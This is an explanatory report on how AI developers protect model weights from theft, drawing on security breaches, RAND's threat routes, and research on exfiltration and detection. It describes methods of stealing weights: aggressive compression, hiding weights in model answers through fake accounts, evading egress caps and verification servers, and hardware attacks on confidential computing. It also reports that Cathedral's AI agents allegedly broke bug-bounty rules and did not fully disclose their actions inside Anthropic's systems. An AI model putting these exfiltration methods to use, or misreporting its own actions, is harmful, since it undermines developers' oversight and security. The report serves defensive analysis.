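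Attackers used a Meta employee's stolen credentials to copy private GitHub repositories (Kovacs, 2026, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*). Meta told SecurityWeek that nobody had breached its internal systems and that about 99% of the stolen material was business data, including code for some of its products. The rest was personal data that staff had put in the repositories by mistake and against company policy, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language summary, *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026). Meta notified about 1,500 people in October 2026, most of them its own employees.

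Meta also replaced credentials that it found in the repositories. LastPass and Cloudflare had misplaced secrets too. LastPass had its encrypted backup key with its source code, and Cloudflare had working tokens in its support cases. Separation protects an asset only while nobody copies it, or a credential that opens it, to somewhere less secure. To check that its separation works, a company therefore has to search its less protected systems for such copies. Meta has begun to do this by scanning its repositories for user data.

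### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral tested Anthropic under a bug-bounty programme, in which a company lets outsiders look for security flaws and rewards them for reporting any.

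The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral called the results a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary software were enough to get into one of the most advanced companies. It said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

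Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contact details and basic user account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours Cathedral claimed probably cover only the successful attempt.

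Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also said it had "no evidence that anyone exploited these vulnerabilities outside of Cathedral" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

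The two companies disagree more about what the break-in means than about what the agents reached. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so a dramatic result helps it win customers, while Anthropic would like the public to think the damage was small. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though connected applications are a difficult problem for everyone.

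The result is consistent with good separation between Anthropic's business systems and its weights, but it is a weak test of that separation. Cathedral had permission to look for flaws and says it limited its own access. A thief would have used the messages and account records to look for a way further in. Anthropic's monitoring might have stopped such a thief in time, but it flagged only some of Cathedral's activity.

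In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, said they had entered the internal code repository of another AI company, OpenAI, before reporting the flaws to it (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026); CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Source code is a different asset from weights, but it can describe the systems that hold them, and LastPass's code contained an encrypted key to its backups.

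### What does "the weights were not accessed" establish?

After a break-in, an AI company may base its claim that nobody reached its weights on the design of its systems or on its logs. A design can make access impossible with the credentials the intruder had, but logs can only show whether anyone used a route the company was recording.

A company can truthfully report that its logs show no sign of theft even if they were unlikely to catch one, but the report is stronger evidence if they were likely to. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder copied the weights, and the company then reports no sign of it. If the logs would have revealed 90% of such thefts, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%. If they would have revealed only 20%, it falls only to about 8%.

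In 2022, LastPass made a true but misleading statement about a breach. On September 15, its chief executive wrote that there was "no evidence that this incident involved any access to customer data". He was referring to the first incident, and the regulator later agreed that it had exposed no customer data. But the intruder was already copying the backups when the statement appeared. The regulator dates the copying from August 19 to September 22, while a LastPass document quoted in *LastPass breach update* gives September 8 to 22.

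LastPass's records were incomplete as well. The intruder had tampered with evidence on the developer's laptop, and a scheduled system upgrade had coincided with the first incident, so investigators never established how the intruder got in or everything the intruder did. In October, an automatic alert from Amazon's cloud went to a mailing list made up mostly of staff at a sister company. The people on the list were unsure who should deal with it, and LastPass's security team didn't hear about it for 18 days. LastPass got confirmation of the theft from Amazon only on December 15.

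Other companies have had to revise early statements, as CrowdSec did a day after its first announcement. OpenAI first said the Mixpanel breach affected users of its API, and more than three weeks later added that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected. This corrected the wording, since OpenAI had notified everyone affected at the same time.

The most useful statement a company could make after a breach would explain which systems hold copies of the weights, whether the intruder's credentials worked on any of them, and what period the logs cover. It would be more credible if an outside investigator had checked logs that the intruder could not alter. Companies seldom publish that much. For example, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the attack compromised its production systems or its intellectual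 property, which presumably includes the weights.

Anthropic's statement has some support from Cathedral, an unfriendly source. Cathedral would have had a strong incentive to say so if its agents had reached model weights, and the reported contents of its draft don't include any weights. This is fairly good evidence about Cathedral's own test, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it found no evidence of other intruders using the same flaws earlier.

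Even a complete statement about weights covers only one kind of loss. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. The Next Web reported that they had apparently guessed the model's web address, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. The group could use the model without copying its weights. The developer can end this kind of access, though it could not stop someone from using a stolen copy. Until it does, the group has the abilities the restriction was meant to withhold.

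### Can staff records help a later attack?

An intruder who reaches only business systems may still learn how to reach the asset. *LastPass breach update* suggests that the intruder learned from the first incident which four employees could open the backups. Four people are much easier to attack than a whole company, and one of them had an outdated media program at home.

Internal messages are probably the most useful of the records that Cathedral's agents reached. They can show who works on which model, what people call their projects and whom they ask for access, which would help someone pose as a colleague. They may also contain credentials that staff pasted in. The attacker who read Cloudflare's wiki in 2023 looked for pages about credential rotation and about the response to the Okta breach.

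Salary records are less likely to help with a technical attack, though they could help someone choose an employee to bribe. Names alone add little, because many researchers at AI companies put their names on papers and list their jobs online.

A company can make such information less useful by ensuring no single employee can give up the asset, even if tricked, hacked or bribed. At LastPass, knowing the right name was useful because one engineer's vault held two of the three secrets needed to open the backups, and the intruder already had the third. If opening them had required two engineers on company-managed laptops, the intruder would have needed to compromise both. Developers can also protect model weights with hardware that limits what even an administrator can copy.

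## How stealing model weights differs from stealing passwords

The intruders at Okta, Cloudflare and LastPass stole credentials or used them to steal everything else. Model weights are also secrets that a thief can copy, but they differ from credentials in four ways, only one of which clearly helps the defender.

The difference that helps defenders is size. An access key may be 40 characters long, so an intruder can read it off a screen. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up two terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes, which is about 50 billion times as much data as the key. A thief has to send the weights through a network or carry them out on a storage device, and either gives the company a chance to notice.

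The second difference is that a company can cancel a stolen key, even if it discovers the theft a week later, but it cannot cancel a stolen model. Discovering the theft of weights that late changes little, so a developer has to catch the thief during the transfer. The developer does not have to do so immediately, because an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one.

Third, model weights have to be unencrypted when a computer uses them. LastPass and 1Password can store vaults that they cannot open, because only the customer's device needs the contents. An AI developer can encrypt weights on disk and in transit, but the chips that run the model need the unencrypted numbers. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models.

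Finally, many people and machines need the weights every day, from public-facing servers to researchers. This mostly helps the attacker, since each user and server is a possible way in. But as RAND pointed out, most of these uses don't require unrestricted access to the weights. Customers need only answers, and many researchers need only to run experiments, so a developer can give them an interface that makes copying the weights difficult.

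### The 38 routes to the weights

RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights and grouped them into nine categories. Known breaches at security companies and their suppliers closely match some of these categories but barely match others.

| Category | Routes | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The Flash zero-day at RSA; outdated Plex software at LastPass |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | The saved password at Okta; four unrotated credentials at Cloudflare |
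| Undermining the access control system | 4 | RSA's stolen seeds; Microsoft's stolen signing key |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft's test account; Trivy's misconfigured job |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | SolarWinds; Trivy and LiteLLM |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion | 5 | Insiders who misused their access |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Almost none; the tampering with LiteLLM comes closest |
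| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Almost none; spies recorded traffic on network equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | None |

The last three categories contain 15 of the 38 routes. AI-specific attacks include getting a model to run an attacker's code and reconstructing its weights from its answers. Unusual access covers wiretaps, ways into networks with no outside connection, and side channels, which reveal a computer's secrets through signals such as its timing or radio emissions. Physical access ranges from a doctored cable to an armed break-in. One such cable, on sale for $180, can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

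Thieves who want credentials rarely have to enter a building, because a stolen login works from anywhere. Model weights are large files, so if a developer guards its network well, thieves may find it more attractive to steal a drive or bribe a technician. The lack of known physical attacks on security firms is therefore weak evidence that AI developers can ignore such attacks.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about attacks that use physical access, unusual access, suppliers or human intelligence, and largely agreed about ordinary digital break-ins. They had little confidence in any estimate for AI-specific attacks. For eight of the 38 attack routes, they thought an attack was likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. The breaches at security firms are therefore a good guide to attacks that experts already understand, but not to what a state might do to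 steal a frontier model.

### What the higher security levels require

Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. These are the main additions from SL3 upwards:

| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | Few central locations, on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with output limits built into hardware | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
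| Using weights | Only through software that hinders copying; several people approve sensitive access | Confidential computing; special hardware for every outside connection | Very few connections; no way to recover a lost key |
| Suppliers | As secure as the company itself | Audited hardware; only approved programs can run | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
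| Staff | Programme to detect insiders | Occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone |
| Testing | Elite outside team, including simulated insiders | Regular attempts to steal the weights | The company's own search for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

To see the logic of the last row, suppose each layer lets through one attack in ten (an invented figure). Two layers would let through one in 100, four would let through one in 10,000, and eight would let through one in 100 million. As with LastPass's three secrets, this only works if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all the layers, an intruder needs only that account.

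The measures also become much more disruptive at the upper levels. At SL5, even a serious fault in a production system would not justify connecting an outside device to the isolated network to fix it. Some experts thought a developer could not secure its weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expected better interfaces to reduce this conflict, since a researcher who can run a model but not copy it poses less risk.

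### How long does the transfer take?

Sending two terabytes (16 trillion bits) at 10 million bits per second takes about 18.5 days, which would give a security team a reasonable chance to notice. Compression shortens the transfer, and developers already shrink models to half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply.

A thief can compress the weights further than that, because ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, while the stolen file doesn't have to work until the thief repairs it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested how much this helps. The method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the most similar entry in a list of typical patterns. It then compresses the remaining errors the same way, up to four times. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate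 weights from the list and trains the model briefly to repair the damage.

The main experiment compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model that started from random numbers and got the same retraining scored 25.6%, so the retraining did not supply the knowledge. At the same level of compression, a model compressed with a leading conventional method scored no better than guessing.

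Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The transfer times for a two-terabyte model would be:

| Connection speed | Uncompressed | 4-fold | 14-fold | 160-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 13 days | 28 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 32 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 19 minutes | 100 seconds |

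The last column is speculative. The paper suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, because the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals. But the researchers did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

The evidence for larger models is mixed even at lower compression. Qwen2-7B's MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. It got only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, which may explain the difference. A frontier model is hundreds of times larger than either, so the 14-fold figure suggests only that 18.5 days may be far too optimistic.

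### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

An intruder may not be able to open a connection and send a large file. Brown and colleagues therefore consider an intruder who controls the server that runs the model, while the company inspects all outgoing data. The intruder sets up fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to those accounts. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking data is called steganography.

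They estimate the number of days needed as

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, an estimate for GPT-4, with up to 200,000 fake accounts and a tenth of the output carrying hidden data. At those upper limits, the formula gives the following times:

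| Daily output per account | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. An image or a recording contains far more data than a page of text, so it can hide more stolen data. A developer could reduce this risk by producing images and speech on separate machines that receive only text from the servers holding the language model's weights.

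The model also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the intruder a 0.2% chance of completing a 6,000-day theft undetected and an 83% chance for a 188-day one. These percentages depend heavily on the daily rate, which is arbitrary and stays the same however much the intruder does. In practice, 200,000 fake accounts would probably attract attention, and so might compressing the weights on the company's own servers. The stolen copy would also be worse than the original, because compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, and the small Qwen model had already dropped to 48.4% at 0.58 bits.

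Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights to make them harder to steal. One was to train a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A more promising method was to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker could undo the rearrangement for a single layer fairly easily, but recovering a whole model that way seemed much harder.

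The third method was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary retraining, though the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark can help a company identify a stolen model and find the server it came from, but it cannot get the model back.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It applies however the thief hides or encrypts the data, because the thief still has to send a certain number of bits. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from systems that hold its model weights.

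The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. To make the theft of two uncompressed terabytes take a year, a company would have to cap total output at about half a megabit per second, enough to serve roughly 180,000 people ten pages of text each per day. If the thief can compress the weights 14-fold, the cap has to be 14 times lower, enough for only about 13,000 people.

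A public chatbot has to send out far more data than a strict cap would allow. With 100 million daily users, the figure Brown and colleagues assume, its text alone comes to three terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the whole model. A strict cap suits research clusters and storage systems, which have little need to send much data out. For public servers, the company can cap each machine separately, so that an intruder who controls one machine can use only a small share of the total traffic.

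An attacker could get around the limit by stealing a second copy from outside the capped network, such as a training snapshot forgotten in ordinary cloud storage. Another likely failure is that somebody grants an exception to move a model between data centres and forgets to reverse it. SL4 puts the limit in hardware partly because an intruder with an administrator's password cannot easily change it there.

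### Checking answers for hidden data

When a cap on outgoing data has to be high, a company can check whether its model produced the answers that leave its servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a system for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. One of the five researchers works at Anthropic.

The method relies on how a language model chooses words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. Running the same model again with the same question and seed should therefore produce almost exactly the same tokens. Small differences can occur because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In the experiments, rounding could have changed the choice for only about 2% of tokens. An intruder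 who hides data in an answer has to change some tokens, and most of the replacements will be tokens that an untampered run would not have produced.

The server that passes answers to customers records each question, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and checks how likely an honest run would have been to pick each token. It can process a complete answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing the answer one token at a time. If an answer differs too much from what an honest run would be likely to produce, the verification server alerts the security team.

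The researchers tested the system on four open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real chatbot users. They calculated the most data that an attacker using any encoding could hide by choosing only among tokens the check would accept. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, this maximum was less than 0.5% of what an intruder could otherwise send, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. If a company sends out as much data in a day as its model contains, the minimum time for a theft rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

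Compression would cancel much of this gain. A thief who can shrink the weights 14-fold would need about 14 days instead of 200. That is still far longer than the roughly two hours needed without the check, and it gives a security team time to respond.

The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens and the company checks a billion of them a day, there could be up to 10 million false alarms a day at the first rate, or 100,000 at the second. Either way, staff could not examine each one, so the system would have to combine the results by customer or machine. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how best to do this.

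Their guarantee also requires that the intruder can take the weights out only through the model's answers, not through side channels or stolen hardware. The intruder must also be unable to reach the verification server or the records, or to predict which answers the system will check. The researchers acknowledge that an intruder might find questions that leave the choice of token open more often.

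Ordinary lapses could break most of these conditions. If one service account could log in to both the inference servers and the verification server, an intruder could change the check or its records, much as the LastPass intruder tampered with evidence on a developer's laptop. The alerts also have to reach someone who will act on them. LastPass's security team missed a cloud alert for 18 days.

### Confidential computing and hardware that keeps the weights

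The defences above are designed for an intruder who can read the weights on the server. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the intruder from reading them. The weights stay encrypted until they enter a protected part of the chip, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. To get the decryption key, the chip sends a separate key server an attestation, a signed statement that proves which software the chip is running. The key server releases the key only if the software has not been altered.

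RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on only two points, one of which was that confidential computing was the best next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, it was not ready for production use. OpenAI has also proposed it, calling it trusted computing for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*.

Confidential computing protects weights from other software on the machine, but not from a flaw in the approved software, which has to read the weights to do its job. It is also weaker against someone who can touch the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secrets that make attestations trustworthy. Physical access, the category with no counterpart at security firms, therefore matters more once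 the digital defences improve.

The most worrying hygiene failure is a key server with outdated rules. If the server still accepts an old software version with a known flaw, an intruder can run that version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Keeping a spare copy of the key somewhere convenient would be just as bad, and the SL5 rule against key recovery is designed to prevent it.

A stricter design would use hardware that never releases the weights. Banks and certificate companies already keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign a message on request but have no command for handing over the key. RAND recommended developing a similar device that would run an AI model, accepting questions and returning answers. Building one is much harder because a key fits on a small chip and is used for one simple operation. A frontier model fills the memory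 of many powerful chips that constantly exchange data, so the sealed part might have to be a whole rack of computers.

Such a device would protect only the copy inside it. Training produces the weights elsewhere, and researchers need versions they can modify, so a snapshot left on a research server would make the device pointless, as would a maintenance mode that engineers forgot to disable. Hardware also can't stop people from learning about a model through its answers. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the exact final layer of a model using only the public interface, although one layer is far from a working copy.

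### What AI companies promise

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at least 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have safety policies that cover the security of model weights. A company can promise particular measures, such as encryption, or a result, such as keeping out criminal groups. Promising a result is more informative because it also shows which attackers the company does not expect to stop.

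Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, named after a level on its own scale. Earlier versions of the policy, which set the standard for those protections, did not require them to stop certain insiders, or states that specifically target the company. The policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unless competitors do too.

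Anthropic's current position is weaker than its earlier one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's reason for the change is that a careful company that pauses may leave the lead to careless ones. That is a serious argument about the overall risk from AI, but it does not make Anthropic's own weights any safer from theft by a state. The company has promised to fund ambitious research on keeping out the best-resourced attackers and to keep central logs of all its important AI development work.

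OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly commits the company to security measures. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, logs access, and blocks most outgoing traffic by default from the isolated environments where models run. The framework does not specify which attackers these measures should stop, although a critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already called for the company to state which attackers it planned to resist and which it did not.

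OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which that post names, requires safeguards for models that reach its "Critical" level of dangerous ability, even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company had already begun to isolate its research systems more strictly, so that breaking into one job or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. These changes are meant mainly to contain the models, but they would also slow down someone trying to steal the weights.

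The 2025 frameworks of the other three companies differ in how much they reveal. Google DeepMind recommended levels on RAND's scale, from SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves much room for interpretation. xAI aimed to stop motivated attackers not working for a state, which implies no promise to stop states. None of the five companies promised that its current models were safe from a determined effort by a leading intelligence agency. Such a promise would have been hard to believe, since RAND thought SL5 impossible in 2024.

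### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet this duty. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a company can comply by describing modest precautions and carrying them out.

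Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that lost a complete model to a foreign intelligence service might therefore have no duty to report it under that definition.

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027. New York will require published frameworks, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The audits could be valuable because outsiders currently have little information about how well model weights are protected. OpenAI's security programme has passed standard commercial assessments (SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001), but these cover general security controls and don't establish which class of attacker could steal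 the weights.

### Can a developer isolate weights better than a vendor can isolate its product?

The comparison with security firms may seem unfair to AI companies. SolarWinds had to distribute its software to thousands of networks, and customers had to give it broad access. An AI developer can keep its weights in a few guarded buildings and send users only the model's answers. It can also separate the weights from its sales and personnel systems, as Anthropic says it had done when Cathedral's agents got into its business software.

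Being able to isolate the weights is an advantage, and most of the SL3 and SL4 measures depend on it, but isolation can be expensive and slow down research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one example. After an incident in July that involved Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. In mid-August, many of those involving Astra were still on hold, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

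The episode suggests that a leading developer's research systems had been more open than the company later thought acceptable. It also shows that a developer can restrict them quickly when it has a strong enough reason. Competitors that do not pause put pressure on a company to loosen the restrictions again, much as an outage led Microsoft to stop rotating its signing keys.

Some openness is also unavoidable, because customers have to reach the model. For this reason, RAND exempted production use from complete isolation even at SL5. Companies that let customers run a model on-premises give up still more control, which makes their situation much closer to that of SolarWinds.

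### Are weights worth stealing if open models are close behind?

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best models that companies sell access to, so a thief could wait and download something similar for free. This reduces the value of stealing a model that is already on sale, especially for criminals who want a capable model without safeguards but do not need the best one.

Because stolen weights lose value as open models improve, defences that only slow a theft are also more useful. Suppose an open-weight model will match the stolen one in 90 days. A theft that takes 14 days gives the thief 76 days of advantage, and one that takes 200 days gives none. A company would then only need to delay the thief until open models catch up. Rinberg and colleagues make a similar point about thefts that last months or years, since the model may be obsolete before the copy is complete.

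The argument is weaker for models that nobody can buy yet. OpenAI was already worried about Astra's abilities in August, before it released the model, and a thief who took the weights then would have gained a lead of more than the usual few months. Even a short lead can matter a great deal with such a model, because an intelligence service that used it to find zero-days for 76 days could keep exploiting some of them long after everyone else had caught up.

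The gap may not stay small either. American agencies have alleged that Chinese developers distill American models. If distillation accounts for much of those developers' progress, better protection of the American models would widen the gap and make the weights more worth stealing. The gap could also widen if developers of open-weight models stop publishing their best ones.

### Training methods may be harder to protect

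A competitor that learns how to train a better model may not need to steal one. RAND's second study of AI theft, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. It lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge and proposes five security levels similar to those for weights.

Like a password, one of these insights can be small enough to convey in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A two-page description might take up 5 kilobytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send in four thousandths of a second, so egress limits are useless against it. And as with weights, nobody can revoke an insight after a thief has learned it.

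Insights are also spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot secure them all in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. At the lower levels, this mostly extends normal security practice. Protection against the strongest states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work. Many researchers would dislike these measures, which might also slow the research that produces the insights. The breach at Mercor suggests that the problem extends to suppliers of training data.

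Protecting the weights would still leave a large part of an AI company's advantage exposed, because a thief could steal its insights into how to build models. But the thief would still need chips, data, skilled staff and probably months of training to turn those insights into a model, whereas someone who stole the weights would need only enough computers to run them. The insights may well be worth more to a rival developer or a state with a large AI programme, but the weights are much more useful to a criminal group or anyone who wants to use a dangerous model immediately.

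## Insiders at security firms and AI companies

An AI company cannot hide its training methods from the researchers who use them, and some of its engineers have to work on the systems that hold its weights. Any of these people could steal what they work with. Firewalls and login checks do little to stop them, because they have permission to use the systems.

The word "insider" covers four kinds of people. A thief steals for money or to further a career. A recruit helps a state or criminal gang that has paid, persuaded or threatened them. An impostor gets hired under a false identity. A careless employee lets an outsider take over their account, as the LastPass engineer with the outdated media program did.

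Cases involving a careless employee belong with outside attacks, because the employee has not misused their access. Insider theft also needs different remedies. A physical security key can keep an outsider out of an honest employee's account, but it does not stop an employee who steals, because they already have a key. Investigators also have to allow for a thief trying to mislead them, whereas they can usually expect an honest employee to help.

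The other three kinds can overlap. A recruit may work mainly for money, and an impostor may also work for a state.

### A thief, a recruit and an impostor

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris, makes exploits, which are tools for breaking into devices through flaws in their software. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts under which the broker paid Williams in cryptocurrency for the components and then for continuing support. The theft cost his employer $35 million, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

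Williams would probably have passed most background checks. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren. Zetter reported in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that he also had access to all of Trenchant's products. His lawyer argued that he had sold only the products he thought least likely to cause harm, but a prosecutor said they could have given Russia access to millions of devices. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators caught him, but the thefts went on for three years, so Trenchant's controls did not stop him quickly.

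The recruit worked at CrowdStrike, which sells a widely used security agent. In November 2025 a gang called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted pictures of CrowdStrike's internal screens and claimed to have broken in through a supplier. CrowdStrike denied that anyone had compromised its systems. It said an internal investigation had found that an insider had photographed his screen and shared the pictures. It said it had dismissed him the month before and referred the case to the police. In *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*, Arghire reported the gang's claim that it had paid $25,000 for data, access and login cookies.

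Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, listed the case among the gang's attempts to recruit insiders. It called the insider an employee, but Arghire found it unclear whether he was an employee or a contractor. No public evidence suggests that the gang threatened him, and he may have approached the gang himself.

In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to recognise scams, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team. The new hire was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a photo altered with AI. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that the applicant had passed four video interviews, a background check and a reference check. Sjouwerman, the company's founder, later judged the background check inadequate.

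KnowBe4 caught the impostor on the evening of July 15, when security software on his work laptop detected suspicious activity, including malware. Security staff contacted the new engineer, who said he was fixing a slow router and then stopped replying. They cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts. KnowBe4 gives new employees very restricted access, so he had not reached any production systems, and the company lost no data.

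A more patient impostor might have lasted much longer. Sjouwerman said that many of these workers actually do the job and send much of their pay to North Korea. An engineer who did good work for a year and installed nothing suspicious would have given the security agent little to detect, and would probably have had wider access by then. Known cases involve only insiders who were careless or unlucky enough to get caught, so they are weak evidence of how common such insiders are.

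### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The best-documented AI case concerns the designs of Google's data centres. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

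According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The files would help someone build a system for training large models, but the department listed no model weights among the stolen secrets.

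In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The Wire China reported that prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding sent the secrets to anyone. His lawyers described him as an ordinary entrepreneur who had copied his own notes.

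On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

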